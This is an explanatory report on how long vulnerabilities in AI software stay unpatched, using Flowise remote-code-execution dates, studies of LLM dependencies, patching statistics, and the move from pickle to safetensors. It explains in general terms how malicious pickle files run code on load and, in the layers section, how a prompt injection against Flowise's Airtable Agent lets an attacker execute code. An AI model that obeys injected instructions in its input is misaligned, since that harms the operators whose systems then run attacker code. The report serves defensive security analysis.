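# The lag between disclosure and deployed fixes for vulnerabilities in AI software

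## What is the lag, and what are its stages?

The lag is the time between the publication of a vulnerability and its removal from a running system. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. Developers usually correct the flaw in a new version of the software, but someone still has to hear of that version, install it and restart the program. Until then, an attacker who has read about the flaw can use it.

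AI software includes AI models and the programs that train them, run them and connect them to other systems. Most of these programs have dependencies, which are separately maintained packages that a program needs in order to run. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code of 52 openly published large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots and coding assistants). It found 482 distinct Python packages in use, 388 of them from outside Python's standard library. The project that makes a component is upstream, and whoever builds on it or runs it is downstream. A flaw in the component passes downstream, and eventually the fix does too.

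### Records, scores and pins

Disclosure means making a flaw's existence public, in any form. Developers usually do this in an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and lists the versions that contain it and the version that fixes it. A disclosed flaw normally also gets a CVE record, an entry in a public catalogue, with an identifier made of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2025-59528.

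Many records have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Analysts derive the score by judging whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how hard the attack is, whether it needs an account or a user's click, and how much damage it would do. A high score means that a successful attack would be easy and harmful, but the score does not measure how many attacks have happened or will happen.

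Projects commonly list their dependencies in a configuration file. Liu and colleagues found such a file in 30 of the 52 repositories, with 11.9 entries on average. An entry may be a version pin, which tells the installer to use one exact version. For example, "torch==1.10.0" installs only release 1.10.0 of the PyTorch library. Pins make an installation repeatable and protect a program from updates that would break it. They also keep a project on a vulnerable version after upstream has released a fix, until somebody edits the line.

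### Seven dates

Liu and colleagues divide the life of a vulnerability into introduction, discovery, fix and disclosure. Tracking a fix until it is installed on a running machine also requires the dates when the vulnerability was reported to the maintainers, when downstream projects adopted the fix, and when it was installed.

| Stage | Date | Event that sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | T(introduction) | Release of the first version that contains the flaw |
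| Discovery | T(discovery) | Someone inside or outside the project identifies the flaw |
| Report | T(report) | The finder tells the maintainers |
| Fix | T(fix) | Release of the first version without the flaw |
| Disclosure | T(disclosure) | First publication of the flaw's existence |
| Adoption | T(adoption) | A downstream project releases a version that uses the fixed component |
| Installation | T(installation) | One particular system starts running the fixed version |

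"The lag", without further qualification, is T(installation) − T(disclosure). Other intervals get their own names:

- The undisclosed period is T(disclosure) − T(introduction). For half of the flaws that Liu and colleagues studied, it exceeded 56.2 months.
- The repair time is T(fix) − T(report). Tenable, a security firm, reported a flaw in the agent-building tool Langflow in January 2026, and The Stack (2026) puts the maintainers' time to acknowledge and fix it at six months.
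- The adoption delay is T(adoption) − T(fix). It applies only where another project stands between the flawed component and the person running it.
- The patching delay is T(installation) − T(fix), and it contains any adoption delay.

Fix and disclosure can come in either order, as Liu and colleagues note. If disclosure comes first, the lag splits into two parts:

T(installation) − T(disclosure) = [T(fix) − T(disclosure)] + [T(installation) − T(fix)]

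During the first stage, from disclosure to the release of a fix, users cannot patch. They can only switch the software off, shield it from the network or accept the risk. If the fix comes before disclosure, this stage has a negative length, and users who update promptly may be safe before the public hears of the flaw. This order is better for users, but in open-source projects anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what the developers repaired. A fix may therefore reveal a flaw before any advisory does.

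Each system has its own T(installation), while the other dates apply to a flaw or a project as a whole. A single vulnerability therefore has a separate lag for each system running the software, and any summary figure has to be a median or a share. Systems that nobody updates have no T(installation), so their lag keeps growing, and a study that leaves them out will underestimate the typical lag.

### A dated example: Flowise

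Flowise is an open-source platform for building LLM applications by dragging and dropping components. One component, the CustomMCP node, connects an application to an outside server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools. The user enters the connection settings as text, which Flowise has to convert into data. According to GCVE's *Flowise has Remote Code Execution vulnerability* (2025), a copy of the project's advisory, Flowise did this by passing the text to a JavaScript function that executes any code in the text. Anyone able to send settings to the server could therefore run commands on it over a network, which is known as remote code execution.

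SonicWall's *FlowiseAI Custom MCP Node Remote Code Execution* describes a one-line fix that replaced the dangerous function with a parser that reads data without executing anything. Snyk's *flowise vulnerabilities* dates the last release without the fix, 3.0.5, to 11 August 2025 and the release with it, 3.0.6, to 15 September. The matching entry in Flowise's release notes is "Bugfix/JSON5 Parsing", which doesn't mention security.

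T(fix) is therefore 15 September 2025. T(disclosure) is harder to settle. SonicWall dates the maintainer's advisory to 13 September, and GCVE dates its appearance in GitHub's advisory database to 15 September. The CVE record, MITRE's *Flowise has Remote Code Execution vulnerability* (2025), dates from 22 September, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD, 2025) received the same text from GitHub that day. The fix came two days after disclosure if measured from the maintainer's advisory, but a week before disclosure if measured from the CVE record.

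An earlier candidate for T(disclosure) is 14 August 2025, when the security firm JFrog published *Flowise JS injection remote code execution* (2025), which describes a flaw in the same part of the server and offers no mitigation. That flaw has a different identifier, CVE-2025-55346, and a different discoverer, but the later advisory for it, OSV's *Flowise vulnerable to RCE via Dynamic function constructor injection*, traces the problem to the same function in the same file. On that evidence the two records describe one flaw, so T(disclosure) moves back to 14 August, and the flaw was public for 32 days before a fixed release existed.

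The two records also differ on severity and affected versions. CVE-2025-59528 scores 10.0 and CVE-2025-55346 scores 9.8, because the records differ on whether a successful attack also harms systems beyond the vulnerable program. The difference in versions matters more in practice. MITRE lists only 3.0.5 as affected, whereas SonicWall starts the range at 2.2.7-patch.1, many releases earlier. Snyk's counts fit the wider range, with three critical flaws in each of 3.0.3, 3.0.4 and 3.0.5, and two in 3.0.6. A tool that checked installed versions against the CVE record alone would report version 3.0.4 as unaffected, probably wrongly. The OSV entry for CVE-2025-55346 ends its range at 2.2.7-patch.1 and lists no fixed version, so a user who relied on it would not learn that 3.0.6 fixed the flaw.

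Reports of attacks came the following spring. *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* (Paganini, 2026) reproduces the announcement by Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, a firm that tracks which vulnerabilities are being exploited. VulnCheck's sensors had detected "first-time exploitation", all from a single internet address. longform.social gives the date as 6 April 2026, 203 days after the fixed release and 196 days after the CVE record. Condon told The Hacker News (2026) that the flaw had been public for more than six months and that defenders had had time to patch.

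"First" here means first seen by VulnCheck, so attacks elsewhere may have begun sooner. SonicWall also reports exploitation in an undated post, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in the CVE record, on the day it was published, that a working demonstration of the attack existed. Attacks had started by April 2026 at the latest, but that date is not a T(installation) for anybody.

### Why "exposed" does not mean "unpatched"

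Condon also announced that 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise instances were on the public internet. SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs* notes that it is unclear how many of them ran a vulnerable version. News reports gave the figure alongside news of the attacks, so a reader could easily mistake it for the number of vulnerable servers.

An exposed instance is one that anyone can reach over the internet, and an unpatched instance is one that runs a version with the flaw. An attack requires an instance that is both. According to SonicWall, the CustomMCP component must also be present, as it is by default, and the attacker needs a valid access token unless the owner has left authentication off. The advisory describes an attacker who needs a token, while the severity score is based on one who needs none, and both are correct because the requirement depends on how the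 server is configured.

The count also leaves out Flowise servers inside company networks, which a scan of the public internet does not detect. Such a server may still run version 3.0.5 and be open to an intruder who already has access to the network. The 12,000 to 15,000 figure is thus roughly an upper limit on the number of servers that outsiders could attack directly in April 2026. Estimating how many had installed the fix would require determining the version on each server.

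A server that has the fix for one flaw may still be vulnerable to others. Snyk attributes 2 critical and 11 high-severity vulnerabilities to version 3.0.6 itself, so an owner who patched in September 2025 and then stopped updating is still exposed to those. Official updates have since ended. Flowise (2026) announced a code freeze on 27 July 2026, scheduled its repository to be archived on 10 August, and advised teams to maintain their own copies of the code. For a flaw found after that, T(fix) depends on whoever maintains the copy in use.

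### Two kinds of delay

The Flowise servers that still ran 3.0.5 in April 2026 are an example of the patching delay, in which a specific fix exists but the owner has not installed it. The repetition delay occurs when someone writes a flaw into new software even though developers already understand that type of flaw and its remedy. Its length is T(introduction) for the new flaw minus the date the remedy for that type became public.

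For example, VulnCheck (2026) reported in June 2026 that NVIDIA's GEN3C let an attacker without an account run code through the interface that accepts requests for the model. The cause was pickle, Python's built-in format for serialization (turning program objects into bytes for storage or transmission). Loading a pickle can run code that its author put in it. Programmers understood this danger long before GEN3C existed, but knowing about it did not give GEN3C's users a fix to install.

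The same code base may already contain the remedy. Flowise ran user-supplied code elsewhere in the platform in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted powers, but according to OSV, the MCP settings bypassed it. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Flowise package* describes a similar gap in how Flowise handled stored credentials. The developers had written a function to mask secrets before the server sent them out, but it covered only fields of the "password" type. Many credentials, including cloud access keys, were in ordinary text fields, which the server returned in full.

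People confuse the two delays because both produce headlines about an old problem in an AI product. Faster updates shorten the patching delay but don't prevent repeated flaws, which developers can prevent only while writing and reviewing code. Once a repeated flaw ships, it starts its own sequence of seven dates and may then have a patching delay too.

Incomplete fixes make it harder to say when a vulnerability was fixed. Snyk describes a way around Flowise's access controls that remained because the fix for CVE-2025-58434 was incomplete, and lists no version that fixes the remaining flaw. A user who installed the earlier fix the day it came out would count as patched but still be vulnerable. In such cases, T(fix) should be the date of the release that closes the whole flaw, if there is one.

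### Three layers, and what a fix is in each

The seven dates suit ordinary program code best. An AI system also has model files and a model whose behaviour comes from training, and what counts as a fix differs for each.

**Surrounding code** includes inference servers (software that loads a model and answers requests to it), agent frameworks (software that connects a model to tools, data and other programs) and platforms such as Flowise. A fix is a change to the source code, which users receive as a new version. All seven dates apply, and an owner can check the version number to see whether the fix is in place, if the records give the correct version range.

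**Model files** hold a model's weights, the numbers it has learned. If the file is a pickle, opening it can run an attacker's code. The publisher can convert the weights to a format that cannot carry code, and the makers of loading software can make their programs reject the unsafe format or restrict what it can do. Neither step removes copies that people have already downloaded, and a model file often has no version record for an update tool to check. For this layer, the useful T(installation) is the date a given system stops loading unsafe files.

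**Model behaviour** is the hardest layer to fit to the scheme. The standard example is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in its input that its operator did not intend as an instruction. There is no faulty line of code to replace, so developers retrain the model or filter its input. This may make attacks succeed less often, but "fixed" then means a lower success rate against the attacks that somebody tried. Delivery can be much faster than in the other layers when a company runs the model on its own servers, because every customer gets the replacement as soon as the company switches over. People who downloaded the weights must each replace their copy.

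The layers meet when software acts on a model's output. OSV's *Flowise*, an advisory from Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, describes a prompt injection against the Airtable Agent component of version 3.0.13 that lets an attacker without an account run code on the server. Retraining the model might make it harder to manipulate. Changing the component so that it no longer runs the resulting code with the server's privileges would block this attack even when the manipulation succeeds, and owners could install that change like any other update.

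## How long does the lag last in AI software?

Liu and colleagues measured three intervals for the packages that LLM projects depend on: how long a flaw existed before anyone disclosed it, how long users then waited for a fix, and how long projects took to adopt that fix. They did not measure how long it took to install fixes on running machines, so any estimate of that last step must rely on studies of software in general.

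Liu and colleagues started from a literature review that had identified 72 LLMs. They searched GitHub for the code of each one, added seven popular models that the review had missed, and ended up with 52 repositories. They then looked up the packages that the code imports in Snyk's vulnerability database and found 890 vulnerabilities in these packages. A project may import a package without ever calling the faulty function, so the study measures potential exposure, as they acknowledge.

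### Survival curves and half-life

Researchers often measure delays like these with a survival curve so that they can include systems that are still unpatched. The curve, S(t), gives the share of cases still vulnerable t days after the start date. The half-life is the number of days until S(t) first falls to 0.5 or below.

Suppose ten servers run a vulnerable version on the day the fix comes out. Their owners patch two on day 3 and two more on day 10. On day 12, two unpatched servers drop out of the scan, and nobody knows whether they are ever patched. A fifth server is patched on day 20, and the last three are still vulnerable when the study ends on day 90.

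The usual way to calculate the curve is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Each time somebody patches, it multiplies the current share by the fraction of servers still under observation that stayed unpatched:

- S(3) = 8/10 = 0.80
- S(10) = 0.80 × 6/8 = 0.60
- S(20) = 0.60 × 3/4 = 0.45

The half-life is 20 days. The two lost servers count as vulnerable until day 12 and then leave the calculation. Counting only the five patched servers, with delays of 3, 3, 10, 10 and 20 days, would give a median of 10 days, half as long. The half-life also doesn't show that three servers were still vulnerable on day 90, so it helps to check where the curve flattens as well.

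Liu and colleagues used this estimator, but it can only correct for cases that are in the data. Their curve for the time from introduction to disclosure contains only disclosed flaws, so it leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, and these may be the oldest.

### From introduction to fix

The half-life of flaws from introduction to disclosure was 56.2 months, or about 4.7 years. Critical flaws were disclosed soonest. Many flaws were disclosed within months, but some stayed undisclosed for more than a decade.

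Developers had released a fix before disclosure for 68.9% of the flaws. They released one after disclosure for another 28%, with a median wait of 25 days (15 days for critical flaws), and never fixed the remaining 3.1%. The 32 days that Flowise users waited after JFrog's post were fairly typical for a fix released after disclosure. The unfixed flaws tended to be in less popular projects, with a median of 13,079 GitHub stars (bookmarks from users), compared with 63,144 for projects that fixed theirs.

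The 25-day median depends heavily on one release of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Version 2.1.4 fixed 117 low-severity flaws at once. The dataset holds about 156 low-severity flaws, and developers fixed about 115 of them after disclosure. On these counts, at least 76 of the flaws fixed in version 2.1.4 had already been disclosed. That is roughly three in ten of the 250 or so late fixes across all severities. Because so many fixes shipped together, the median reflects far fewer separate decisions than there are flaws.

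### From fix to adoption

A fixed package helps a downstream project only if the project's dependency file lets the installer choose it. In 25 of the 33 repositories with a dependency file, at least one entry allowed a vulnerable version. The total of 33 comes from the paper's results, but its description of the sample gives 30. If 25 is right, the share is 76% of 33 or 83% of 30. Across all 52 repositories, including those with no dependency file to check, it is 48%.

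An entry that allows a vulnerable version may not lead users to install it, and whether it does depends on the type of entry. Among version pins, 19.8% named a vulnerable version, and anyone who follows those pins gets that version. The code for StarCoder, a model that writes programs, pinned tqdm 4.65.0 and transformers 4.28.1, both of which had known flaws. Among looser entries, which accept a range of versions, 28.5% included a vulnerable one. These figures don't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that loose entries carry more risk, because an installer setting up a new system will normally pick the newest release that fits. An entry such as "transformers>=4.28.1" can therefore count as vulnerable even though new users get the fix.

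To see how maintainers responded, Liu and colleagues searched the repositories' history for words such as "security" and "CVE". They read the 914 accepted code changes they found and judged that 100 fixed real vulnerabilities. All 100 came from 9 of the 52 repositories, and 79 of them updated a dependency. Half of those updates came within 11 days of the dependency's fixed release. Updates became rare after about 100 days, and the slowest took 502 days.

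Eleven days is quick, but the figure covers only the updates that happened, like the median of the five patched servers in the example. It leaves out the other 43 repositories. Some of them may have had nothing to update, and others may have updated without mentioning security, as Flowise did in its release notes. Popular projects also supplied most of the changes, and the number of changes per project correlated very strongly with its stars (0.966). An ordinary LLM repository could easily take much longer to adopt a fix, or never adopt it.

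The median 25-day wait for a fix and the median 11-day wait for adoption also can't be added to get a median total of 36 days, because they cover different groups. The first covers only flaws with a late fix, while the second covers updates in nine repositories, and many of those updates may concern flaws that developers fixed before disclosure.

The choice of repositories also limits the findings. Most of the sample came from a review of academic papers, and the repositories date from 2021 on average. Much of this is research code, whose authors may have had little reason to maintain it after publication. An old pinned dependency in such a repository does no harm if nobody runs the code. The sample was not designed to cover inference servers or agent frameworks such as Flowise, where slow updates are more dangerous because the software accepts requests over a network.

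### Is this slower than other Python software?

Liu and colleagues compare their figure of 56.2 months with the 39 months found in an earlier study by Alfadel, Costa and Shihab, which covered 1,396 vulnerability reports in 698 Python packages. They suggest that packages used by LLMs have had less community scrutiny. There are good reasons to doubt that the 17-month gap reflects anything about AI.

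Three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, account for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities, or 71%. Each vulnerability counts once towards the median, so these three packages largely determine it. TensorFlow alone supplied 200 of the 239 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2021. Django, a framework for building websites, and Ansible, a tool for administering servers, are not AI software. Both are old and widely used, so a lack of scrutiny is unlikely to explain their share of the result. Liu and colleagues give no separate median for the other 258 vulnerabilities, which would be more useful.

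The two groups also overlap, since the packages in LLM repositories are Python packages. The start of each interval depends on the version range in the vulnerability record, and that range is often unreliable. For one Flowise flaw, two sources list first vulnerable versions that are many releases apart. If a record lists every version before the fix as affected, the flaw will look as old as the package, even if a developer introduced the flaw last year.

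The LLM group does better on another measure from the same two studies, the share of vulnerabilities fixed only after public disclosure. Liu and colleagues report 28% for their own sample and about 41% for the Python study. In these cases, users know of a flaw but cannot yet patch it. The dominance of three packages affects this comparison too, so it doesn't show that AI software is fixed faster. But anyone who treats the 56.2 months as evidence that AI software is fixed slowly should also count the 28% as evidence against that view.

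### How long vendors take to produce a fix

The time from report to fix has hardly changed in ten years, according to *SoK*, a November 2026 preprint by Lbath, Suri and colleagues. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey paper) examines whether AI systems that find and repair vulnerabilities have changed how quickly people fix them.

The work has two parts. In the first, AI agents collected more than 50,000 sources and rated what such systems had achieved on real software, and two of the researchers reviewed the resulting list of 128 dated steps. Only the second part is relevant to the lag. It uses public records for software of all kinds, including more than 300,000 CVE records, the bug tracker for Google's Chrome browser, and the advisories of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors privately and gives them 120 days to release a fix.

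Each Zero Day Initiative advisory gives the dates when the vendor received the report and when the fix came out, so the repair time is T(fix) − T(report). Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of the 14,738 advisories, spread over the quarters since 2016. The median repair time was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It stayed in that range in 2026 even though the number of new CVE records from January to October rose from 39,638 to 89,749. The most recent quarter had the highest median in the series, 148 days, but it covered only six weeks and 28 fixed cases, which is too few to establish a trend.

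The yearly medians all fall just short of the 120-day deadline. Many vendors probably schedule their work around it. If so, the medians reflect the programme's rules as much as the difficulty of the repairs. Chrome's developers were faster, with a median of 50 days for outside reports from 2020 to 2023 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Langflow's six months, mentioned earlier, would be slow by either standard, but one case isn't enough to conclude that AI projects are slow in general.

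Both medians cover only reports that led to a fix, and many reports never do. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes and found that maintainers had fixed between 58% and 94% of reports that the finders selected carefully, but only 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. For example, the AI company Anthropic sent 3,216 reports directly to outside maintainers, who had fixed 165 of them by November 2026. They had also fixed 464 of another 1,871 reports that an outside firm had reviewed first. Some of the unfixed reports may have been recent. The programmes' reports also differed in severity and validity, so the difference in fix rates isn't necessarily due to how the finders sent them.

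The same records give another reason to be careful with the 56.2-month figure. In software whose flaws could be dated, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of that increase followed the general rise in reports, but old flaws also became a larger share of the total. A median age can therefore rise because people have started to search old code more thoroughly, which is an improvement, so a long undisclosed period may reflect past neglect, recent effort or both.

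### How long organisations take to install it

For the final stage, Lbath and colleagues cite a finding by the telecommunications company Verizon that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. These are the flaws in a catalogue kept by CISA, which adds a CVE when it has reliable evidence of an attack. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) confirms the figure and gives 38% for the year before. The median time to full resolution rose from 32 days to 43. According to CyberScoop, the data came from more than 13,000 organisations.

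Organisations had not fully remediated 74% of these flaws, but CPO Magazine reports that this includes 58% they had partially remediated. The remaining 16% had no recorded progress. Full remediation is a strict test because one missed machine is enough to fail it. If an organisation has ten affected machines, and each independently has a 91% chance of getting the patch, the organisation will patch all ten only 39% of the time.

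The median of 43 days presumably covers only the cases that organisations fully resolved, like the 10 days in the server example. If organisations fully resolved only 26% of cases, a survival curve for all the cases would never have reached the halfway point, and there would be no half-life to report.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a survival curve from Qualys, a security firm that supplied part of Verizon's data. It counts instances, meaning one flaw on one machine. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024, so the half-life was under four weeks. The curve then flattened, leaving about 9% of instances, or 47 million, unlikely to be closed.

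Abbasi attributes the worse result to the amount of work. Qualys counted 527.3 million instances in 2025, almost eight times as many as four reporting cycles earlier, while the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. He concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and that organisations need to automate it. Qualys sells products that automate patching, so his conclusion deserves more scepticism than the counts.

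Neither dataset measures the patching delay exactly as defined here, because Abbasi counts from the date CISA lists a flaw and Verizon counts from the date an organisation detects it. The fix may have been available long before either date. For the Flowise flaw, VulnCheck first reported attacks 203 days after the fixed release. An owner who waited for that report and then patched within a week would have a patching delay of about seven months, but counting from the report would give a delay of at most a week.

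The catalogue also lists the flaws that organisations have the most reason to patch, so other flaws probably take longer to patch. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research in which a patch for software on office computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

Verizon and Qualys do not report AI software separately. The closest published category may be development tools. *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), by Tenable, which also contributed data, found that development tools had the highest share of unremediated assets of any product category. But the share was above 50% in nearly every category, and development tools include a lot of software unrelated to AI. The data also predate the sharp rise in disclosures in 2026, because Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents only up to the end of October 2025.

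### Which stage is longest?

The table compares these results. A dash means that the studies discussed here give no comparable figure.

| Measure | Packages used by LLM projects | Other software | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to disclosure, median | 56.2 months | 39 months (Python packages) | Liu and colleagues |
| Share fixed only after disclosure | 28% | 41% (Python packages) | Liu and colleagues |
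| Report to fix, median | – | 96 to 119 days (Zero Day Initiative); 36 to 45 days (Chrome, 2026) | Lbath and colleagues |
| Disclosure to fix, median for late fixes | 25 days | – | Liu and colleagues |
| Fix to adoption, median for updates made | 11 days | – | Liu and colleagues |
| Detection to removal throughout an organisation, median | – | 43 days, probably for finished cases only | Verizon |

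The interval before disclosure lasts years, while the others last weeks or months. It is not part of the lag, though, and users cannot shorten it by updating faster, because there is usually no fix to install until someone finds the flaw.

Patching delay is probably the longest part of the lag. About 69% of the flaws in LLM dependencies already had a fix on the day of disclosure, so their entire lag was patching delay. For most of the others, users waited a few weeks for a fix. When organisations removed a flaw completely, they took a median of six weeks, but in most cases they did not finish. This conclusion draws on a study of AI dependencies and data on ordinary business software, so it assumes that people who run AI systems patch about as fast as everyone else. They may be slower, for instance because an update could break a working model.

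These studies do not show that the lag is longer for AI software than for other software. Only the first two rows of the table have figures for both, and they point in opposite directions. Both rows depend mostly on three packages, two of which are not AI software. A proper test would follow AI servers and ordinary web servers from the day a fix is released and plot a survival curve for each group.

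## Why did unsafe model files stay in use after a safe format existed?

Safetensors, a file format that stores model weights but no code, came out in September 2022. About nine in ten popular models published since mid-2025 don't use pickle, the older, unsafe format. Pickle remains mainly in older models, in models that need to store more than arrays of numbers, and in loading software whose developers wanted existing files to keep working.

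### How loading a pickle can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions. To load it, Python runs a small interpreter that follows the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile that instructions add items to or take items from. Most instructions only add a number or some text to the stack, or gather items into a list. When the interpreter reaches the stop instruction, it returns the top item on the stack as the loaded object.

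*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of instruction that can do harm. An import fetches a Python function or class by name. An invocation calls it with arguments from the file. An alteration changes an existing object, which may belong to the running program rather than the model.

Pickle has these instructions because some objects are hard to rebuild from data alone. A class can name a function that will rebuild its objects, along with the arguments to use. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, give the example of a tensor, an array of numbers, whose class names a function that reads weights from a file. When someone saves the tensor, Python writes both names into the pickle. When someone loads it, the interpreter does the following:

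1. It imports the function with the stored name.
2. It puts the name of the weights file on the stack.
3. It calls the function with that file name.
4. It leaves the resulting tensor on the stack.

The pickle format doesn't restrict a file to naming functions that rebuild the model. An attacker can write a pickle that names a function for running operating-system commands, and the interpreter will call it during loading. The victim doesn't have to use the model, and checking the loaded object is too late.

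Many users don't know they are loading a pickle. PyTorch, the main library for building models, can pack pickles inside an archive, and its torch.load function finds and runs them.

### What safetensors leaves out

Hugging Face, which runs the Hub, the largest public site for sharing models, describes the safetensors format in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). A file starts with a header of at most 100 MB that describes the tensors, including their shapes and where each one starts and ends. The raw numbers follow. A program reads the header, finds the right bytes and treats them as an array. The format has no way to specify an import or a function call. It also can't hold a complete Python object, so the loading program has to supply the model's code.

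Even a format that contains no executable code can have a faulty loader, so Hugging Face and two partners paid for an outside audit. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues reviewed the code from 20 to 24 March 2023 and delivered their final report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (2023), on 3 May. They reported ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high severity. One medium-severity finding was that anyone could append data to a valid file. A single file could then be valid in two formats, and two programs could load different models from it.

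The partners' announcement, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, says that the partners had fixed this problem and that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to code execution. But the auditors found that the tool for converting PyTorch files was vulnerable to code execution, though they could not determine the severity. A converter has to load the old pickle before it can write the new file.

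### From the first warning to a safe default

By 2001, Python's developers were discussing the danger of loading untrusted pickle data. In the bug report *Security review of pickle/marshal docs* (2001), Jeremy Hylton wrote on 8 November that, as far as he could tell, pickle's original requirements did not include secure loading from untrusted sources. A week later, Barry Warsaw announced on the same tracker that he had rewritten the documentation. The security page in the Python 2.2 documentation, *3.14.6 Security*, says it is "never a good idea to unpickle an untrusted string whose origins are dubious", and the current documentation has a similar warning.

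Early versions also had a partial defence, in which the loader refused to call certain functions unless a programmer had marked them as safe. Python dropped this check in version 2.3. In *PEP 307*, van Rossum and Peters (2003) argued that the check gave "a false sense of security" because nobody had done the audit needed to prove that it worked, and bugs made it easy to bypass.

Two remedies for unsafe model files appeared in late 2022. Hugging Face released safetensors, and PyTorch 1.13 added a weights_only option to torch.load, which users had to turn on themselves. The option restricts loading to functions and classes on an allowlist, mostly those needed to rebuild tensors, which revives the idea that Python had abandoned.

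PyTorch began warning in version 2.4 that the default would change. The developer mikaylagawarecki then announced the switch in *BC-Breaking Change*, for test builds and for version 2.6 onwards. PyTorch (2025) dates the release of version 2.6 to 29 January 2025. Kellas and colleagues date it to November 2024, which is probably when the test builds changed. More than two years passed between PyTorch adding the safer option and making it the default.

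The restricted mode had a serious flaw of its own. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (18 April 2025) describes remote code execution through torch.load in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, even with weights_only switched on. The vulnerability has a severity score of 9.3. The advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, credits Ji'an Zhou with the discovery. Zhou points out that PyTorch's documentation had presented this setting as safe, so the flaw affected people who had followed the security advice.

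Version 2.6 contained the fix, so T(fix) came 79 days before T(disclosure). The same release changed the default for weights_only, which PyTorch calls a compatibility-breaking change. A team that stayed on 2.5.1 so that its old models would load missed the fix. If a team installed 2.6 but set weights_only to False, it had the fixed version but still ran any code in the files it loaded, and a tool that checks only version numbers would report that team as safe.

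### How many models still use pickle?

In the most recent count, Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of the 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They first found 10,125 files with any of 13 extensions that can indicate a pickle. They counted as pickles the 8,859 for which Hugging Face's scanner had produced a valid result. They checked the other 1,266 themselves, for example by loading PyTorch files in an isolated container, and confirmed 685. The most popular of the repositories with pickles, published by OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

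Kellas and colleagues got a much higher figure for March 2025, the last of ten measurements they made over about two years. Based on file extensions, about 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle. They put the pickle-only share at 21%, but their count of 4,553 such repositories would be 27% if it refers to the same month.

The 45% figure from Kellas and colleagues covers popular models of any age, whereas the 9% figure from Qin and colleagues covers only new ones, so the difference doesn't show that pickle use fell that much in a year. File extensions can also mislead, but only 580 of the 10,125 suspected pickle files turned out not to be pickles, so this probably explains little of the gap. Most likely, most developers now publish new models without pickle, while older models stay online and in use.

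Download counts are harder to interpret, because a repository's count doesn't show which file the user loaded. In the study by Kellas and colleagues, repositories with a pickle had about 2.1 billion downloads a month, but some 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors. According to EleutherAI, Hugging Face's transformers library chooses the safetensors file if the user has safetensors installed. The 400 million or so monthly downloads from pickle-only repositories, about a fifth of the total, are a better guide to how often people load pickles.

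*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counted 22,834 model files in 4,023 repositories and found 13,466 of them (59%) in formats it classed as unsafe. That percentage is a share of files, so a repository with many training snapshots weighed more than one with a single file. The unsafe category also included formats other than pickle.

### What kept the old format alive

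Kellas and colleagues note that developers often keep the pickle after conversion so that older programs can still load the model. Where no safe copy exists, a user can request one. Hugging Face's *What is safetensors ?* describes a service that downloads the pickle, converts it on Hugging Face's machines and submits the result to the repository as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 83.5% of the service's pull requests remained unmerged.

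Other models are harder to move to the safe format because their files hold more than weights. Saving a whole PyTorch model object, and not just its tensors, creates a file that depends on Python classes. Such files fail to load under the new default. In the announcement, mikaylagawarecki tells users to set weights_only to False for them, which takes a few seconds but removes the protection entirely. For NumPy arrays and some other objects, users can instead add the necessary functions to the allowlist one at a time.

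Library developers sometimes make that choice for their users. One model for flair, a text-processing library, had more than a million downloads when Kellas and colleagues examined it. Its documentation tells users to load it with a flair function, which turns off the restricted mode because flair models need classes outside PyTorch's list. A user who follows the instructions may never see the setting.

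Habit was another reason. LWN, a news site covering open-source software, notes that pickle appeals to programmers because it stores complex objects without custom code. For years beginners could learn pickle without hearing about the danger. Stufft (2013), in *Tutorial recommends pickle module without any warning of insecurity*, complained that Python's official tutorial presented pickle as the standard way to save data, twelve years after the warning went into the reference documentation. In 2023, EleutherAI's announcement still described the risk as well known in computer security but not among machine-learning developers in general.

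The projects' maintainers also had reasons to go slowly. Hugging Face planned to wait several months before its transformers library saved models as safetensors by default, so that users with fairly old installations could still open new models. PyTorch has moved more slowly. In April 2026, Hugging Face was still working with PyTorch's developers on using safetensors in the library's core.

### Why scanners miss attacks and flag safe files

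Hugging Face scans the pickle files that people upload. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists three model scanners in use there (JFrog's, Guardian and PickleScan) and two general malware scanners. According to Hugging Face, Matthieu Maitre started PickleScan, and Microsoft and Hugging Face contributed to it.

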